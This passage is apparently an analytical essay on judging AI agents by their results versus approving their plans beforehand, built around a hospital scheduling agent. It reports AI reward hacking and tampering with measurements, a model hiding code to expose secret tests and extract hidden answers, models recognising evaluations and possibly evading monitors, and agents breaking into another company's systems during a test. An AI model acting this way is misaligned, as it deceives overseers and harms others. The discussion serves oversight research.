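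The exercise would have its own errors, since surgeons might work more slowly on a sixth day and patients might miss more Saturday appointments. The managers could measure both during the month-long trial and correct the model. The letters differ because last year's records contain no answers from patients the hospital could not reach.

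## Results that are gamed, late or irreversible

A judge has less protection with most work that people hand to an agent than with a game or a formal proof. There are reasonable answers to the objections that an agent can game its results, that results may arrive late and that some harm is irreversible, but several of these answers get weaker as agents become more capable.

### Gaming a badly chosen measure

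In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Goodhart's law is now mostly known as the warning that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

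Part of the effect needs no dishonesty. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus random error:

*M* = *G* + error

Anyone who picks the option with the highest *M* selects partly for a high *G* and partly for a lucky error. Suppose the hospital's agent predicts how many operations a month each possible timetable would allow, and chooses the highest prediction. The true numbers and the prediction errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 operations. The best-scoring of ten timetables will then have a predicted gain of about 22 operations over the average and a real gain of about 11. For the best of a thousand, the figures are about 46 and 23. The wider search is better for patients, but it also roughly doubles the managers' overestimate of the gain.

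El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when very large gaps between a measure and its goal are common enough, pushing the measure higher becomes useless for the goal (the weak law) or harmful to it (the strong law). If one timetable in ten thousand gets an enormous score because the program counts an empty theatre as a completed session, a wide enough search will find and choose that timetable. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the relationship between measure and goal may hold only within the range where people observed it. Preparing a theatre in 20 minutes instead of 40 lets staff get more done, but nobody can clean it in 5.

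People and agents can also change their behaviour to suit the measure. In the early 2000s the government rated English hospitals and ambulance services on about 50 kinds of target, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent. The LSE quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who has no doubt that the targets worked.

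Bevan and Hood also found hospitals that cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the weeks when officials measured waits in emergency departments. Some made patients queue in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes a study which found that the targets reduced waiting but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmissions. Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, an outsider cannot tell whether all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the figures are false. They could not say how much of England's improvement was genuine.

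The hospital's rule about unanswered letters likewise shortens the list without any false records. The managers could remove most of the incentive for this kind of reward hacking by choosing a better measure, such as the number of people who have had their operation.

### Interfering with the measurement

A better measure does not help if the agent records patients as treated when they have never seen a surgeon. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish gaming a reward from tampering with the process that produces it. An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward, as the hospital's agent would if it edited the managers' report to leave out everyone who has waited more than a year. It can also tamper with the program's inputs, for example by entering operations that never took place. In one of Farquhar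 and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent did this by blocking a camera.

The National Audit Office found that staff had inappropriately adjusted the waiting lists of nine NHS trusts in England, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some were junior employees following a wrong procedure, while others appear to have manipulated the figures deliberately. Bevan and Hood report that in five of the nine cases, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* recommended that independent, external teams investigate such cases.

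Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its reward. A design flaw that leaves the reward open to tampering may have no effect until the agent is able to exploit it. Everitt and colleagues expected tampering to become more common as agents improved. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* still left active manipulation out of its predictions, on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak for it, but warned that later models might be capable of it.

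In June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR 2026). METR gives models software tasks and estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if it tries to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed one task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

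If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Choosing between them requires deciding which answers the model obtained legitimately, so METR could not score the results without examining how the model reached its answers. The lowest figure also depends on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating it missed was counted as a success.

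In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Stronger models do not always game their measures more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools and found exploits in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5 per cent of the tasks without an exploit, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at 82 per cent and used exploits in 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without its reinforcement learning, which had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The comparison suggests that training can greatly affect how often a model uses exploits, but *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models.

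Some evidence suggests that ability matters too. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, and only once they could also predict, to a measurable degree, what the evaluator would accept. These findings fit Everitt and colleagues' account fairly well. Greater capability gives an agent more ways to game or tamper, and its training affects whether it uses them.

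### Measures the agent cannot reach

One way to prevent reward tampering is to remove the incentive for it. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that evaluate every plan with their current reward function, so they gain nothing by replacing it. They claim that their designs prevent tampering from becoming an instrumental goal, however capable the agent becomes. The claim applies to agents that pursue reward in the way they assume, and they leave aside whether training would produce such an agent.

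A principal can check a reported result against a second measure that the agent does not control. According to official figures for 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90 per cent of their emergency department patients within four hours, but in an independent survey only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap that large is a good reason to inspect the records.

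NHS England has applied the same idea to its unexplained waiting-list removals by linking the list to separate records of appointments and hospital admissions. It found that at least 73 per cent of the unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87 per cent of the pathways that hospitals reported as completed. Mass removal of untreated patients is therefore a poor explanation for most of the removals. But a patient who had an appointment may still need an operation, and the linked records don't show which patients do.

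Judging results also depends on someone wanting to check them. Bevan and Hood thought that the government was neglecting to audit the data behind its reported successes. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex of ministers' answers to MPs, leaves a similar impression. In 2025/26, NHS England paid £32.5 million for exercises to check the waiting list, but the health department does not hold a central count of the pathways they removed.

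Keeping a measure secret helps because people adapt to the measures they know about. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood thought that if he had known officials were using the method and where its threshold lay, he would probably have kept his numbers below it.

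As agents become more capable, secret checks lose more of their value than random ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found tests that METR had hidden from it, and a more capable agent might infer what its managers look at from the questions they ask. But if the managers pick names at random for their telephone check after the agent has struck people off, even a very intelligent agent cannot know beforehand whom they will pick. It could still strike off mainly people who never answer the phone, or alter the record of the calls. The judge may also lack independence. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

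### Results that arrive late

Honest and well-chosen measures still take time. An agent that takes 200 decisions a day, each with a result that shows after 90 days, will have taken

200 × 90 = 18,000 decisions

before the judge sees the first verdict. She never catches up, because on any later day the most recent 18,000 decisions are still awaiting theirs. If 1 per cent of the agent's decisions are harmful, it will have made 180 harmful ones before she learns of any.

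The first verdicts may not settle much either. Suppose 1 per cent is the normal rate of harm and a new rule of the agent's has doubled it. The first day's results will contain about four harmful decisions instead of two, and a harmless rule would produce four or more on about one day in seven. After a week the judge will have seen about 28 instead of 14, which is hard to put down to chance. By then the agent has taken 19,400 decisions. (Telling skill from luck is harder when she has no normal rate to compare with.)

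The delay is more harmful with a more capable agent, mainly because the agent is faster. At 2,000 decisions a day, it would make 180,000 before the first result came in, because patients would still take as long to recover from their operations. People may also trust a more capable agent with longer tasks. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* lists forecasts over decades, government policy and institutional planning among the tasks for which collecting outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

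When a result takes a long time to arrive, the usual remedy is to judge by an early indicator that stands in for it. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 past hip patients were walking unaided two days after surgery, and that 90 per cent of them were well a year later, compared with 60 per cent of the 200 who were not walking. Walking on the second day then looks like a useful early indicator.

It is a safe substitute only under a strong assumption. Once the judge knows the indicator, knowing what the agent did must tell her nothing further about the long-term result. With *Y* for the long-term result, *S* for the early indicator and *A* for the agent's action:

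P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

The old relationship between *S* and *Y* must also continue to hold. An agent rewarded for the indicator has a reason to break it. The agent might arrange stronger painkillers so that 950 of the next 1,000 patients walk on the second day. Based on the old percentages, we would then expect 885 good results a year later. If the painkillers do nothing for the joint, there will still be only 840, and fewer if walking on a painful hip damages it. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that a measure can track a goal because both depend on a third factor, which here is how well the operation went. Setting the measure directly, without changing that factor, breaks the connection.

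Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those beats. In a large American trial, two of these drugs did suppress the beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

Early indicators are still useful if the judge keeps checking them against the long-term results and changes them when the two stop matching, though this check takes a year for each hip patient. The indicators become less reliable as agents become more capable, because a better agent finds more ways to move an indicator, including some that have nothing to do with the goal.

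Staged rollout handles delay more dependably because the agent makes fewer decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. If the managers limit the agent to 10 decisions a day for the first 90 days, it makes 900 before the first result arrives instead of 18,000. They can then raise the limit as results come in. However, if the agent's decisions are good, most patients have to wait longer to benefit.

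The limit protects patients however clever the agent is, as long as the managers can enforce it. But what they learn from each stage may become less reliable. Some faults appear only at full scale, when Saturday sessions at every hospital in a region compete for the same anaesthetists. A capable agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection.

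### Harm that nobody can undo

A judgment made after an agent has acted can change only what the agent does next. This matters little when someone can repair the damage. Hospital staff can rebook a cancelled appointment or reopen a closed referral with its original date. Money can make up for a wasted train fare or a day's lost wages. It compensates less fully for months of avoidable pain, because the patient has still suffered. No payment or correction can restore a lost life, lost sight, or the confidentiality of records that have been disclosed.

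*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists risks from AI agents, which can be sorted in the same way. A bank may be able to reverse an unauthorised payment. A deleted file is recoverable if there is a backup that the agent has not also deleted. Private data that an agent has made public stays known to whoever copied it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, some of which are costly or irreversible. An agent can also damage the principal's ability to correct its actions, for instance by destroying the only record of the people it removed from a list.

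Delay can turn a reversible harm into an irreversible one. At one large English hospital, Bevan and Hood report, managers met a target for new eye patients by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Staff could have rebooked any of those appointments the next morning. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the delays, and the true number was probably higher. HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, found that the national 18-week target also led hospitals to put new patients ahead of those returning for follow-up. Among eye patients, those returning for glaucoma follow-up have the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss. Abolishing such a target after discovering the harm would protect later patients but would not restore the sight of the 25 who had already lost it.

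Defenders of judging by results can reply that most actions are not like this, and that a principal can let the agent act freely wherever mistakes are easy to correct. This is a good policy, but it requires someone to recognise those cases in advance. A postponed appointment looks easy to correct, for example, but may not be. The principal therefore still has to forecast consequences, at least roughly, and this gets harder as the agent's actions become less familiar.

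Small trials put fewer people at risk while the principal finds out whether a plan is safe, but they often miss rare harms. If a trial of *n* similar and independent cases produces no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For example, the managers might try a new rule for follow-up appointments on 300 patients and find no sight loss. The rule could still cause sight loss in 1 patient in 100, or 180 of the next 18,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need a trial of about 30,000 patients with no cases.

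This arithmetic holds however capable the agent is, as long as it acts the same way after the trial as during it and later cases resemble the earlier ones. Those conditions are harder to rely on if the agent can tell when it is on trial or keeps finding new things to do. The managers can't run a trial of an action that irreversibly affects everyone at once, such as publishing all of the hospital's patient records, so they have to stop it before it happens.

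## Luck, hindsight and the missing comparison in judging by results

The hospital's managers may misjudge the agent even if they count the right thing, the agent cannot alter the count, the figures arrive within a week, and staff can correct any mistake. Results depend partly on luck, and the managers see only what happened, not what would have happened under another plan. Knowing how a decision turned out also tends to affect how people rate it, even when it should make no difference.

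### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments with students to test whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge the thinking behind it. In one, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases. One case described a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

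Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated successes 0.70 points higher. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably reduced the difference. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no, though they still showed the bias, and the eighth was unsure.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than the case revealed, which would make a death a reasonable ground for doubting his judgment. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, such as a choice between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300. They told students that the man choosing knew no more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, students still rated risky choices about 10 points higher when the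 gamble won.

Other researchers have repeated the heart case with far more people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave it to 692 people online, each reading only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, has a smaller gap, with scores of 1.66 and 0.88. The gap was similar when the same people answered again later.

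Only 44 of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said the outcome should not count, and those 44 also rated successes higher. Most of the others thought it should, so they were following their own standard, whereas Baron and Hershey's students mostly did not follow theirs. Telling people about the bias may do little to reduce it in those who don't think it is a mistake.

Professional experience does not remove the bias either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored trainees' decisions in six cases where the diagnosis was unclear. The same decisions received 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or less counted as insufficient, so whether a trainee passed could depend on the patient's luck.

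*Hindsight bias* is a separate error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey describe experiments from 1975 in which Baruch Fischhoff gave people scenarios and asked them for the probabilities of different outcomes. He told some of them what had happened and asked what probability someone without that knowledge would have given. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told. The ending he gave them also affected which facts in the scenario they thought mattered.

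Suppose a manager would have put the chance of many patients missing the hospital's letters at 20 per cent. If many do miss them, hindsight bias may lead her to think that anyone could have seen the chance was 60 per cent. If she had written her forecast down, she could look it up and correct herself. A written forecast would not remove outcome bias, however. She could accept that the chance was 20 per cent and still think worse of the plan because the unlikely happened, as the students did even after being shown the figure of 8 per cent.

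Some apparent remedies for outcome bias failed in Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019). Luck influenced principals' judgments of agents even though the principals could observe the agents' effort perfectly. When principals could choose whether to see the irrelevant information about luck, they did not avoid it. Having independent third parties judge instead did not help either.

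Showing people both endings can reduce the effect of luck on their judgment. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, a study of legal and moral judgment, the outcome affected blame about half as much when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky version of a case. Managers could copy this by asking a reviewer to assess a plan twice, once with a good ending and once with a bad one. They could also ask her to rate the plan before anyone knows the result, though she would then need to understand the plan.

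### When a result is fair evidence about a decision

Results can still be evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both knew. The result gives the judge a reason to change her opinion of the decision only if the decision maker knew something relevant that she doesn't, because the result is then indirect evidence of what that was. For example, a judge who doesn't know the odds a physician faced can reasonably suspect, after a patient dies, that they were poor.

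Results can also improve later decisions. In another of the experiments, 111 students considered whether to let a classmate draw cards on their behalf, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. The classmate had already drawn once from each of two decks. One was an ordinary deck with 26 red and 26 black cards, so a draw from it revealed nothing new about the deck. The other was a "mystery deck" of unknown proportions, so a red card was a reason to draw from it again and a black card was a reason to switch.

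When the classmate started with the mystery deck, he or she always switched afterwards. Switching was sensible after losing but a mistake after winning, yet the students preferred the classmate who had won, the worse decision maker. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won, 13 became more willing to hand over the next decisions and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

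Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change a judge's opinion when she cannot assess the plan herself:

P(bad plan | bad result) = P(bad plan) × P(bad result | bad plan) / P(bad result)

Suppose 90 per cent of the hospital agent's plans are good. Good plans turn out well 90 per cent of the time, and bad plans 60 per cent. After a bad result, the probability that the plan was bad rises from 10 per cent to

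0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31 per cent

After a good result it falls to about 7 per cent. So even after a bad result, the plan was probably a good one.

A superhuman agent is an extreme case of a decision maker who knows more than the judge. By Baron and Hershey's reasoning, the judge should give its results more weight than those of a colleague who has the same information she does. They add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew, which also favours judging capable agents by results.

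But results do not become more informative when the judge has less other evidence. To use Bayes' rule, she needs to know how often good and bad plans of this kind fail, and she may not know this if she cannot follow the plan. A failure is also less likely to mean that the plan was bad when the agent is better. If 98 per cent of its plans are good and the other figures stay the same, the probability that a plan was bad is only about 7.5 per cent after a bad result. A manager who reacts to setbacks as she did with the old agent will usually be blaming the new one for bad luck.

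### Judging decisions that people leave to machines

The available experiments involve fairly simple algorithms and imagined robots, so they are only a rough guide to how people would judge a superhuman agent. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), a principal entrusted a risky investment to another participant, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised that person, either before or after learning how the investment had performed. Knowing the result significantly affected the rewards, whether the person or the algorithm had made the choice.

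Findings from experiments on blame are more mixed. Participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) read about a human, a company or a robot whose action did or did not cause harm. They blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it did not, which reverses the usual pattern. This does not contradict the investment experiment, because people can think a robot chose badly without thinking that a robot can deserve blame.

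*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people judged someone who had delegated a task less harshly after a bad outcome if a machine, rather than a person, had caused the failure. The choice of delegate made no difference after a good outcome. If the public judges hospital managers the same way, it will blame them less when an AI agent strikes sick patients off a list than when a clerk does, which gives managers less reason to check the agent. However, Ismagilova and Ploner did not find participants exploiting this leniency, since participants relied on the algorithm about equally whether their reward came before or after the result.

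### How many results it takes to see past luck

A judge free of every bias would still need a lot of results. Suppose the old way of scheduling gets 50 per cent of patients treated by their target date and the agent gets 60 per cent. The number of patients she needs in each group to detect the difference is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size if there is one. For 60 against 50 per cent,

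*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

For 52 against 50 per cent, the answer is about 9,800. She needs about 25 times as many patients because the gap is a fifth as large and the formula squares it.

A busy hospital could collect 385 cases in each group within weeks. But the formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is often false when one decision affects many people. The 800 patients whose records the agent closed all received the same letter under the same deadline, so a postal strike would have delayed every letter. Their results may be enough to judge that rule, but to judge whether the agent makes good rules in general, the managers would need results from many different rules. At one new rule a month, collecting 385 would take 32 years.

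Rare disasters require even more patience. The 3/*n* limit on the harm that a clean trial can miss comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making a clean record very surprising. If each run has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that is not very safe can easily have a clean record. If it causes a disaster once in every 1,000 runs on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first 1,000 runs without a disaster.

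### The outcome that did not happen

A large number of results still needs something to compare it with. The effect of choosing the agent's plan over an alternative is

effect = *Y*(agent's plan) − *Y*(alternative)

Here *Y*(agent's plan) is the outcome if the managers adopt the plan, and *Y*(alternative) is the outcome if they do something else for the same patients over the same months. The managers can observe only one of these outcomes and have to estimate the other, which is called the *counterfactual*.

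Suppose that in the spring after the Saturday sessions begin, the hospital performs 300 more operations than it did the spring before. The managers are pleased, but if they had spent the same money on another anaesthetist during the week, the hospital would have performed 500 more. Choosing Saturdays therefore led to 200 fewer operations than the alternative would have. That winter, influenza keeps many staff at home and the hospital performs 200 fewer operations than the winter before. The managers wonder whether to cancel the sessions, although without them the hospital would have performed 500 fewer. The sessions added 300 operations that winter, even though the fall in the total made them look like a failure.

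The verdict also depends on which alternative the judge compares the result with. If the spring total would not have changed under the old timetable, the Saturday sessions produced 300 more operations than doing nothing would have, and 200 fewer than hiring the anaesthetist would have. Two managers with the same figures could make different comparisons, both correctly, and so disagree about whether the agent chose well.

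People can still judge a decision by luck when they know what the alternative would have produced. In the roulette experiment, Baron and Hershey also told students what the option not chosen would have paid. Students rated decisions about 5 points higher when the rejected option turned out worse, although that was luck too. The economist Moritz Loewenfeld's model of such comparisons predicts that principals may reward agents for choosing the option the principals themselves like least, because it usually turns out better than the alternatives.

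A worse option can still pay more most of the time. Suppose two options pay out on the roll of a die. Option B pays £1 for a one, £2 for a two and so on up to £6. Option A pays £7 for a one and £1 less than B for any other number. A's possible prizes are £1, £2, £3, £4, £5 and £7, all equally likely. B's are the same except that the highest is £6, so A is plainly better. But B pays £1 more for five of the six numbers. A principal who checks after each roll which option would have paid more will usually conclude that an agent who chose A was wrong.

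The judge needs the average effect over many cases, which she can estimate by assigning cases at random. Suppose 4,000 patients have not answered their letters. A computer picks 2,000 at random, and staff telephone them before closing any records. The other 2,000 get only the letter. Because the groups were chosen by chance, they will be alike on average in age, health and how often they have moved house. If staff then trace both groups in the same way, a large difference in how many people still need surgery but have lost their place is probably due to the calls.

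The hospital could extend this comparison to everyday use by letting the agent schedule a random 90 per cent of patients and holding out the rest, who would be scheduled in the old way. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would then take about 220 held-out patients and 2,000 others. If the agent is better, the held-out patients wait longer than the others.

The groups can also affect each other. If the agent moves 100 operating slots from held-out patients to its own patients, its group gains 100 operations and the other loses 100. The comparison then shows a difference of 200, although the hospital has performed no more operations than before. The managers could prevent this by reserving theatre time for each group. They could also compare whole hospitals, but would then have far fewer independent cases.

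Neither method works for a one-off decision, such as a hospital's merger with its neighbour. If 200 hospitals each faced a large decision and half of them, chosen at random, got the agent's advice, researchers could find out whether the advice helps on average, but not whether any one hospital's merger was a mistake.

Choices that no human would have made cause a different problem. Managers often estimate a counterfactual by searching old records for similar patients whom doctors treated the way the agent now proposes. If doctors did so for one patient in 20, each of those patients can stand in for 20. If no doctor ever did it, the records contain no patients to compare. A randomised trial can fill this gap when the managers can repeat the new treatment safely, but they must first agree to try something whose purpose they may not understand. They must also decide what to measure, and an unfamiliar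 treatment may cause harm that nobody thought to check for. Comparing the agent's results with a held-out group shows only whether the agent did better than people. It would not reveal that the agent had missed a much better plan that no person would have thought of either.

### What accountability does to people

Employers have long had to choose between judging staff by their results and judging them by how they work. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) reviewed research on how each policy affects the people being judged. In the laboratory, people who expected to explain how they reached a decision generally searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities, so that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. They were also less inclined to keep funding a failing project just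 because they had already spent so much on it. Psychologists have suggested that people judged by results feel more stress and learn that they must be accurate without learning how.

The advantage depended on the task. In one set of experiments, outcome accountability reduced performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to weigh a whole pattern at once. In another, people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for something better than the established procedure, though people who abandon a rule don't necessarily find a better one.

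The laboratory findings may overstate the benefits of process accountability. Experimenters usually did not tell participants which procedures their evaluators approved of, so the safest course was to think carefully from every angle. Employees normally know what their employer wants to see, so they can protect themselves by following the approved procedure even after it has stopped working. Experimenters may also have treated the process and outcome groups differently, since an interview about someone's reasoning can seem more respectful than a bonus for the right answer.

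Patil and colleagues conclude that process accountability gives an organisation more control, while outcome accountability encourages people to innovate but also to game poorly understood measures. Outcome accountability can also leave an organisation with successes it cannot repeat, because nobody recorded how they were achieved. Some banks combine the two by limiting the risks that investment staff may take and rewarding returns within those limits. But such combinations often go wrong because people concentrate on one goal at the expense of the other.

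Managers' preferences are an unreliable guide to which policy works. They often assume that results are harder to fake than procedures, and they favour outcome accountability for people they distrust. In surveys that Patil and colleagues describe, American liberals tended to want outcome accountability for companies' hiring, and conservatives tended to want it for state schools. When either side learned that people had cheated on the measure, it blamed the measure if it trusted the cheats and asked for stricter measurement if it didn't.

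Much of this research does not transfer easily to AI agents. Stress, the wish to appear competent and resentment at being distrusted explain some of the effects in people, and there is little reason to assume that training gives an AI system the same reactions. The incentives are more likely to apply to AI agents. An agent rewarded in training only for following an approved procedure gains nothing by finding a better one. If it is rewarded only for results, it gains from any method that produces them, including those its principal would forbid. Training experiments are needed to measure how strongly real agents respond to these incentives.

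The research on outcome bias carries over more directly, because it concerns the judge, who is often still a person. A manager who reviews an AI agent's plan after a patient has died is much like the students who read about the bypass operation, except that nobody has told her the odds.

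## The argument for approving plans before they are carried out

A manager who judges a plan before it is carried out cannot be swayed by good or bad luck in the results. She can also stop a plan that would do irreversible harm. The fuller case for approving plans in advance comes from two proposals for building AI systems, one by Christiano and one by Ought.

### Agents that do what an overseer would approve of

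In 2014 Christiano suggested that advanced AI systems should maximise approval for their actions instead of trying to reach a goal, in a series of blog posts that the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises. His *approval-directed agent* chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers the actions open to it.
2. For each one, it estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that its overseer would give after thinking about the action at length, say for a few hours.
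3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

In this scheme, the overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent predicts her ratings, perhaps from examples she has rated before. An approval-directed agent at the hospital could therefore send its letters without asking the managers if it predicted that they would approve after a few hours' thought. As with formal approval, an action goes ahead because it looks good to the overseer beforehand.

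A goal-directed agent picks whatever action it expects to achieve its goal, regardless of what anyone thinks of that action. An approval-directed agent playing chess would instead choose the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves are better. Consequences still matter, because the overseer rates actions by how she expects them to turn out. But if the agent foresees a benefit that she would miss even after hours of thought, that benefit does not affect its choice.

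The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If she instead gives 0.999 to an unnecessary detour and 0 to a crossing that ends in a collapse, the detour has an expected rating of at least 0.999, so the agent takes it. A committee that can only answer yes or no cannot tell an agent how bad a mistake would be.

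Christiano accepted these limits because of what he expected to happen when designers make mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. By contrast, he expected an overseer who rates actions carelessly to end up with a half-hearted agent, which she would probably notice. Designers also wouldn't have to prepare instructions for every unforeseen situation, since the agent can choose to ask the overseer. He offered these as arguments, not experimental findings.

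### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought made a related case in 2022, starting from how people build machine-learning systems. It placed these systems on a spectrum, with outcome-based systems at one end. Builders of outcome-based systems adjust all the parts together until the final results score well. An example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules. One of its networks represents the position, another predicts what follows a move, and a third evaluates the prospects. Training adjusted these networks jointly to win, so they need not contain anything a person could interpret, even though their separate roles make them look readable.

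Process-based systems are at the other end. Their builders divide a task into steps that make sense on their own, and people supervise each step. Ought's example is someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. The system would clarify which benefit she hopes for and search for studies. It would then discard those that involved people unlike her, were not randomised trials or had a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. She could check each step without waiting to see how her health changed. Many real systems fall between the two ends. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, worked in recognisable steps, but it learned whichever search queries led to highly rated answers.

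One of Ought's two main reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes is that some tasks, such as forecasting over decades, produce outcomes too late to learn from. Developers can easily collect data on whether a video keeps people watching or a short conversation persuades them, because the answer arrives within minutes. If training depends on outcomes, AI systems may get much better at persuasion than at long-range forecasting or policy. Ought thinks people will need help with those harder tasks to manage AI.

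The other reason is that systems will game outcome measures. Ought argues that if compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to get a high score, a sufficiently capable system will eventually do it. People may be able to avoid this if they understand what each component is for and have good reasons to think it does that job.

Ought cites the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust without results. Engineers expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its modules were familiar. But they understood the modules partly because they had tested them, so their trust in the process rested on many smaller outcomes. The hospital's managers are in a similar position with the Saturday sessions, which combine familiar parts, but they have much less experience of how patients respond to a letter that threatens to remove them from a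 list.

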